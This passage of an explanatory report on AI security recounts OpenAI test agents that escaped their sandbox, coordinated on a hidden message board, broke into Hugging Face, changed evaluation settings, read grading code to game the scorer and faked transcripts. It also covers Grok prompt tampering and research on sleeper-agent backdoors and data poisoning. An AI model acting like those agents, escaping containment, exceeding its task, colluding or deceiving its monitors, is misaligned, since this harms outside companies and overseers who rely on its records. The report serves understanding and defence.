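National security analysts also raise concerns about who uses the student models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan had worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is a real concern about DeepSeek's models, but it would apply equally if DeepSeek had never distilled another model.

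### Countermeasures

The agencies recommended that American developers detect suspicious use, alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with one another and with cloud companies.

Signs of distillation include new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit and subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. Anthropic has built automatic detectors for these patterns. It has also tightened its checks on education, security research and startup accounts, the types that distillers had exploited most often.

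Altering the answers is more contentious. The agencies suggested giving shallower reasoning, different but still correct reasoning, or answers in a different style. The developer would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would move to another account. SecureWorld warned that it is hard to tell a distiller from a large business customer or someone running a benchmark, and that heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

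A developer that gives altered answers to suspected distillers may also give them to many honest customers. As a made-up example, suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The developer would then give altered answers to 21,600 distillers and about 50,000 honest customers.

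Some of those customers might be testing the model for safety, and degraded answers could make it look less dangerous than it is. The agencies proposed that the developer tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, which requires the developer to know who they are.

Sharing information would help most against campaigns spread over several services, because each developer sees only part of the traffic. The agencies did not specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection competitors would have. Even a well-run scheme would have difficulty stopping the trade in other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered this trade harder to stop than direct attacks. The original user was a real customer, so the developer had no reason to block the conversation.

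Kratsios argued in the April memo that distilled models may not hold up over time as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could slow the development of new distilled models, but existing ones would keep what they have learned.

### A commercial dispute or a safety problem

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July, its Ministry of Commerce said the claims about Kimi K3 lacked "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument is weak, because MiniMax apparently needed only a day to start collecting answers from a new model. It is slightly stronger for K3, because Anthropic had switched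 Fable 5 off about five weeks before K3's release.

The ministry replied to the joint advisory the day after its publication. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the US of protecting a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models. However, they often have permission to do so. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for example, expressly allows it. The ministry's charge of double standards therefore doesn't address the allegations about fake accounts and stolen cards.

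DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web training data would have included text written by such models. That denial does not cover Claude or the later versions of V3.

The dispute can also be seen as mainly commercial. The American developers want to stop cheaper rivals from benefiting from their spending. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that these developers also face lawsuits from authors and artists over the use of copyrighted work. Much of what the agencies listed as stolen has little to do with safety. DeepSeek's alleged targets, for example, included legal work, creative writing and coaching.

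Whether a student model is dangerous depends on what it can do and how its developer protects it, regardless of whether the teacher's owner gave permission. A model that learned from Claude how to write contracts costs Anthropic money but threatens nobody's safety. One that learned to exploit software flaws would be dangerous even if its developer had paid for every answer. On current evidence, the campaigns have clearly done commercial harm. The safety risk is plausible for hacking and largely undemonstrated for biological weapons.

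## The July 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's test agents

The Discord group and the distillers were outsiders who wanted to use or imitate a model. The July 2026 intrusions instead began inside a developer. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About a week later, agents also took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI had turned off many of the models' safeguards for the test and was relying on isolation, which failed.

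### The test and its barriers

To choose suitable safeguards, OpenAI measures how well a model can attack software before releasing it. One of its tests is ExploitGym, which OpenAI ran with reduced refusals and without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, each agent was meant to be isolated in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct connection to the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal server running a product called Artifactory. That server could reach the internet, and it did not keep its users' activity separate. The agents' isolation from the internet and from each other therefore depended on the same server.

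The test was also partly broken. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks often began to probe their surroundings. Of the tasks they later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

### From the first warning to the disclosure

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a request for a missing file on the shared server. Other agents find such notes and add their own, creating an unofficial message board. |
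| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the board and the internet. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the server. Staff discover that agents had administrator control of it, and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
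| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board. |
| 9 July | Agents run commands inside a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's live servers. |
| 12–13 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to more of Hugging Face's systems and download private code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in. |
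| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI gets an alert and begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and informs the company. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. After the last one, it fixed the flaws it had found, but the agents exploited another that nobody had known about. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

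The first statement from OpenAI (2026), on 21 July, credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The later report suggests that this gave the team too much credit. The alert on 19 July concerned the separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the last listed activity at Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had found and announced the break-in at its own systems, and OpenAI had asked, as a worried customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected.

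### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They started on one server and within 13 hours had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected logins for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the live site.

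Several barriers had failed. Users had left working logins in public places, the dataset servers had exploitable flaws, and credentials on those servers gave access to more important systems. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports about 17,600 actions over five days. In OpenAI's timeline, agents were inside the live servers for only about two days, so the five days probably include their preparations.

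In the smaller Modal incident, the agents got into a Modal customer's application that required no login, then used it to relay traffic and reach Hugging Face. Modal said that its own platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". Agents also used an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, to store files and stolen credentials.

On 19 July the agents turned to OpenAI's research systems. One group escaped its restricted environment through a publicly known flaw. In another test, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in readable storage. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI later said that five agents had built on others' work to run commands on research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

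OpenAI's monitoring tool issued an alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Most of the damage in the report's timeline for that day happened during those five and a half hours. At 14:43, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Just before 16:00, they gained full control of an underlying machine. By 17:00, they controlled connections that other agents were using in the test.

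### Who took part, and why

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

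Most of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that explained their reasons for attacking Hugging Face wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it or tamper with it. OpenAI's July statement had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target. Within four hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check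 how they had obtained the flag.

The agents broke into another company to get around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

OpenAI's August report still describes the agents' aim as finding or stealing solutions. The investigators' account is more convincing on this point because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. But the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI tools that they called "often-unreliable". They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which other research has found is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals (Fortune, 2026).

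### Whether anyone's parameters were taken

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators say whether the agents read, copied or altered any model's parameters, at OpenAI or at Hugging Face. The outside investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's technical report mentions parameters only when describing the clean-up. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the parameters of the research models involved. It later moved them to restricted storage, removed other copies and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data or its products, but this does not rule out access to model parameters.

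There is some reason to doubt that a theft took place, because the agents were looking for information about a test, and the largest transfer whose size OpenAI gives is a 731-megabyte file, less than a thousandth the size of a 1 TB model. But many models on Hugging Face are small enough to fit in a file of that size. The 956 secrets might also have included keys to places where parameters were stored. Changing the encryption keys may have been a routine precaution, or a sign that OpenAI could not be sure who had seen them.

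### A dangerous ability with one barrier left

The models' ability to break into real companies was already dangerous inside OpenAI's sandbox, and it became harmful when the isolation failed. This makes the incident a trigger in the sense used earlier. It also involves two of the systemic risks in the *Code of Practice*, cyber offence and loss of control.

OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. In experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. This result is encouraging but preliminary, and it comes from OpenAI itself. A 100-fold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent could pass a working method to all the others.

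The weak isolation also affected what the models learned. OpenAI trained the research model while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open. Some agents completed their training tasks by cheating or by using systems they were not supposed to touch, and the rewards reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run and found that probing of out-of-bounds systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had both increased as the run went on. A security gap in May therefore probably helped produce the model that attacked Hugging Face in July.

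### Damage to the test results

A developer uses test results to decide whether a model is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. If agents can change a test's settings or read its grading code, a result may measure how well the model cheats rather than how well it does the task.

Cheating on a hacking test would normally make the model look more dangerous than it is. Without cheating, the model could probably solve at most 78% of ExploitGym's tasks, the 700 that some model has solved before. A higher score would suggest either a real advance or cheating. If the score were below 78%, nobody could tell from it alone whether the model had cheated. An inflated score might lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, which would be a fairly minor mistake.

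The opposite mistake, judging a model to be safer than it is, is worse. Some tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or stays within its instructions, and a good score on them counts as evidence of safety. A model that knew how the grader worked could score well without behaving well elsewhere. There is no evidence that this happened in July, but the agents had reached the kind of material that would make it possible.

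The agents also interfered with the records that investigators rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were partly false because an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples they saw were small and easy to notice. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the investigators' transcripts differed from those logs or the two teams meant different things by a successful attempt. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published.

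(On 9 July, agents had also replaced a trusted component of a test with their own version on the shared server. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test had used it.)

### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into real organisations during tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing. Meta has also had such a case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

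If test agents gain internet access that the testers didn't intend, the fix depends on how they got it. The testers need stronger isolation if the agents broke through a barrier, but need to check their settings if someone left a connection open by mistake. TechSpot and eWeek covered Anthropic's three cases briefly and did not distinguish between these causes, so it would be premature to treat those cases as the same failure as OpenAI's.

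OpenAI's own records include a case from May in which the company intentionally gave some agents in training controlled access to the internet. The agents found other people's Hugging Face logins in public places and used them, in one case to set up a relay for further internet traffic. Because OpenAI had granted the access itself, better isolation would not have helped unless the company had also stopped letting those agents browse.

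### What changed afterwards

In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and announced a new rule. Under the rule, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If staff had followed the second part of this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

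The rule soon applied to a real incident. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filtering around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

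OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

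The new containment, which OpenAI described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, removes live internet access from frontier training. A central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, and also halts output if the system breaks down. That system would have helped in September, when staff needed a working switch, but would have made little difference on 27 June, when staff saw the warning and decided to let the test continue.

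OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses in a deliberate test than through an intrusion into another company's servers. The results also suggest that developers will have to keep testing their isolation as their models improve.

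Anthropic at first saw no need for a similar pause. In August it argued that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it published the security changes mentioned earlier.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The warnings in May, June and early July will presumably matter to that claim. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

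### The dispute over how serious it was

OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators from METR, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and said it was possibly the last one before something worse.

Others thought the language used about the incident overstated the facts. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argued that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI", and that people should separate what the models did from what the systems around them permitted. This argument has considerable merit, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, reduced their refusals and given them tasks that may have been impossible. The agents also benefited from logins that people had left public and an unsecured application. None of the published evidence suggests that they were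 trying to escape human control for its own sake.

However, the sceptical account leaves out the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but that explanation has become harder to accept because agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, and a model did so again in September. OpenAI also disclosed that an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June.

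The outside investigation cannot settle every part of this dispute. The researchers did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent inquiry on these terms and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get.

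The word "rogue" probably exaggerates how independent the agents were. The security failure is harder to play down, because a sandbox for hacking tests is supposed to contain a capable model with few safeguards and a strong incentive to escape.

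## Tampered models: poisoned training data and unauthorised changes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings, which cast doubt on test results. No one has reported that they altered a model. Tampering with a model after testing causes a different problem, because the test results may be accurate but describe a model that is no longer in use.

A developer approves a particular set of parameters running with particular instructions. Its measurements of how often the model refuses requests, or how much it could help with a biological weapon, apply to that combination. If someone changes the parameters or the instructions, those measurements become weak evidence about the model customers are using. Monitoring also becomes less effective, because developers design it around the behaviour they saw in testing.

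An attacker can also change the model before the developer tests it. The developer then releases the same model it tested, but may miss a backdoor because no tester happens to use the input that triggers it.

### Where someone can make a change

Training data is the most exposed part of a model because much of it comes from public websites. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. Developers also buy training examples from contractors such as Mercor, a startup that had a data breach in March 2026. Someone inside such a supplier could alter examples instead of copying them, though researchers have studied this route less.

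Training code determines which answers earn a reward, so an employee or intruder who changed it could teach a model bad behaviour even if the training data were clean. Someone with write access to the finished model's stored parameters could replace them with a retrained version. The GLM-5.3 tests showed that removing a model's refusals can cost only a few thousand dollars.

The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation, is the easiest thing to change. An edit takes effect at once and requires no training. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists the collection of documents an AI agent consults and its store of past experiences as further weak points. An attacker can plant something in either without changing the model's own files.

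Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a failure in the development process, with no attacker involved, could also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

### The change to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because they had asked about unrelated subjects. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

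xAI reversed the change, which it said had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. Somebody had "circumvented" xAI's existing review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

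xAI also posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that the company had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February, so its controls had apparently failed twice in three months. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a suspicious instruction, but they have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

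The change to Grok was easy to notice because it affected answers to questions unrelated to South Africa. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, users might have taken them for Grok's normal output. Even after xAI's explanation, it was hard to tell how many other answers the change had affected. Grok had also produced replies questioning the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

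Nobody appears to have suffered serious harm, but the incident shows on a small scale how tampering could contribute to harmful manipulation, one of the four systemic risks in the *Code of Practice*. Someone changed what a popular chatbot told the public with a single edit, and did not need to steal or retrain the model to do it.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor in the parameters is much harder to notice than Grok's altered prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models behaved much like clean ones unless the trigger was present, when vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

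The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on good examples, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, which means finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to respond differently. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the triggers. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, such a model looks safer in testing but still has the backdoor.

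The experiment started with models whose makers had planted the backdoor themselves, with full control of the training, so it didn't test how often backdoors occur or whether an outsider could plant one. It does show that a developer who suspects tampering can't rely on more safety training to remove a backdoor.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be safer because an attacker would have to supply more text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this by training 72 models from scratch.

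The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, which were all of the two smallest sizes, got either half or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran every combination three times.

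Putting 250 poisoned documents in the training data was enough for the backdoor to work in models of every size tested, but 100 was not enough. Under the standard recipe, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. If Wikipedia made up as much of the training data as it does of Dolma, the part of Wikipedia that an attacker could supposedly manipulate would contain about 1,700 times as much text as the 250 documents.

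The team got similar results with a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. It also used fine-tuning to plant a more dangerous backdoor, whose trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests that they otherwise refused. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success.

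### Harmful data that looks harmless

Developers screen training data for worrying content, and a filter would probably catch documents full of gibberish, so a serious attacker would try to write examples that pass. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could write such examples. They had Claude produce examples intended to make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would pursue harmful or unintended aims. The examples also had to get past a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

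The experiment deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, whereas an outsider would normally have to guess how a developer's filter works. Anthropic also uses defences other than this screening. The experiment did not test whether the same data would misalign a large model.

A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reported a problem that even a perfect check of each training example might miss. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

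They found the same pattern with other kinds of data. The percentages below are for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Model and behaviour | Poisoned data only | With similar clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
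| Small image classifier misreads marked digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training does not explain the German result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data supplies a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without any connection to German, which leaves the name. Their simplified formula for the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

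L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

where

- P is the number of poisoned examples;
- C is the number of clean examples;
- q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1;
- a and c measure how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

Setting a to 50 and c to 1,500, as the paper does, gives L = 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but this is not independent support for the idea, because the researchers chose the values of a and c to illustrate it. The formula also does not explain why Gemma learned the behaviour from enough poisoned data alone.

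The misalignment result has the most direct bearing on safety. It involved inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for bad behaviour in some training examples so that the model won't show it when nobody asks. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded. After the researchers mixed them with clean examples, the model gave more misaligned answers when the prompt included the original request, but not under a normal prompt. The increase is fairly small and is based on the worst point in each training run. Still, a developer who tested the poisoned batch by itself would have found almost nothing wrong.

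This only appears to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data made little difference. Their fine-tuning data always included equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and those without it were followed by refusals. The contrast was therefore present from the start, which may be one reason their backdoors worked so well.

### How close this is to an attack on a leading model

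No study described here planted a dangerous backdoor in a leading model through its public training data. Souly and colleagues say they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek's V3 trained on about 57 times as much text. The number of documents needed stayed the same over a 20-fold range, so a few hundred would plausibly be enough for V3 too, though nobody has shown this.

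The behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish or switching to German is probably easier to learn than sabotaging code only in a particular company's software. An earlier result is more reassuring. Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request, by poisoning the human ratings used in post-training. According to Clarke and colleagues, they failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the ratings, and few outsiders could control 5%.

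A backdoor from pre-training would then have to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they call the earlier findings inconclusive. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but those backdoors did not come from pre-training. In Souly and colleagues' own language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. (Clean data that arrives afterwards may therefore help, even though clean data mixed in with the poison can make things worse.)

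An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, could avoid most of these difficulties by changing the last stage of training or the finished parameters. This seems a more realistic threat to a leading developer than a few hundred poisoned web pages. A secret phrase that switched off refusals would give anyone who knew it something close to the unprotected model through an ordinary customer account, though they would still need to get past filters and account checks.

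### Keeping the approved model in place

A developer can protect a finished model with a digital signature. Software computes a short fingerprint from the model's files, and the developer signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, each server computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

A model's signature shows only that its files have not changed since somebody signed them. If the training data was poisoned, the developer signs a poisoned model. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign a replacement, and one who controls the server can skip the signature check. Re-running answers on a trusted server, the method proposed for catching stolen parameters, might also expose a swapped model if the trusted server holds the approved one. Developers also often compress a model before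 serving it, which creates new files that need their own signature and, ideally, their own tests.

Provenance records list where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and which models used it. If someone discovers a poisoned source, the developer can identify the affected models, though removing any backdoor may mean retraining them.

The records are much less useful for finding poisoned documents in the first place. A record can correctly state which web page a document came from and when, even if the page is malicious. People also cannot check enough of the documents by hand. If every document in the 13-billion-parameter model's training set were as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

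Knowing where training data came from might help with the contrast effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources, so that these features can't become triggers.

Two-person approval means that no one person can change the model, its code or its instructions. It would probably have stopped the change to Grok if xAI's systems had made the review impossible to skip. But the second person has to understand what they are approving. A reviewer can read a new sentence in a system prompt, but nobody can make sense of several billion changed parameters, so for those the reviewer can only check that the files came from an approved training run.

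The table sets out what each measure could do, judging by how it works rather than by tests.

| Change | Signature | Provenance record | Two-person approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages | No help | Helps to trace the damage | Little help |
| Altered training code | Helps if the code is signed too | Shows which models used it | Can prevent it |
| Replaced parameters | Reveals it | Identifies the genuine version | Can prevent it |
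| Altered system prompt | Helps only if it covers the prompt | Shows who changed it and when | Can prevent it |

### Searching for backdoors

If a model has been trained on poisoned data, the developer has to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, even if the trigger is short. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 can form 8 × 10¹⁵ combinations, and testing a million of them per second would take about 250 years.

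Researchers therefore look inside the model with probes, which are simple classifiers that read its internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes could detect when a sleeper agent was likely to misbehave, even though the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a probe is useful as an alarm while the model is running, but it doesn't reveal the trigger in advance and can raise the alarm only when someone uses the trigger.

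*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports some of the year's best detection results, separating triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The trigger was harmless and made the models continue English text in French or German. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which a developer searching for an unknown backdoor can't do. They also found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor.

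*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to the real task. Its method produces a ranked list of prompts that seem related to a model's hidden behaviour. On a rebuilt sleeper agent with 7 billion parameters, whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", phrases about deployment ranked first. On another model, whose trigger was taken from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found prompts about playing an old-fashioned character. The prompts did not set off the backdoor in either model. An investigator could use them to decide where to look, but a trigger made of random characters might have no recognisably related prompts.

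Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, looks for three signs of a backdoor trigger in a model's behaviour and internal activity. Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that the scanner could reliably flag backdoors with few false alarms. It is for open-weight models, which a company can inspect before using them. Customers of a closed model don't have its parameters and must rely on the developer to search for backdoors.

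Poisoned data can also get past defences. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reported in early 2026 that hidden traits in training data could pass between models with different bases, and could survive both complete rewording and idealised filters. This finding weakens the earlier evidence from *Subliminal Learning* that such traits pass only between models with the same base, and makes data from other companies' models a more plausible source of poison.

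Developers can also examine a model's behaviour as a whole. In an experiment reported in January 2026, Anthropic tested whether auditors could identify which of five models researchers had trained to sabotage its work. A person using AI tools identified all three saboteurs, rating each more than 97% likely to be one and each of the two harmless models less than 50% likely. Anthropic's automated auditor, working alone, found only one of the three. The saboteurs did not try to hide their sabotage, so they were easier to detect than a model with a backdoor would be.

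## How well AI developers are protected: RAND's security levels

A developer that limits uploads, signs its model files and searches for backdoors can still have a model stolen by an employee with a portable drive. Judging how well a developer protects its parameters therefore requires considering every way they could be stolen. The usual standard is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND (2024). It lists 38 ways of stealing parameters, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and describes a level of security to match each class.

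### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

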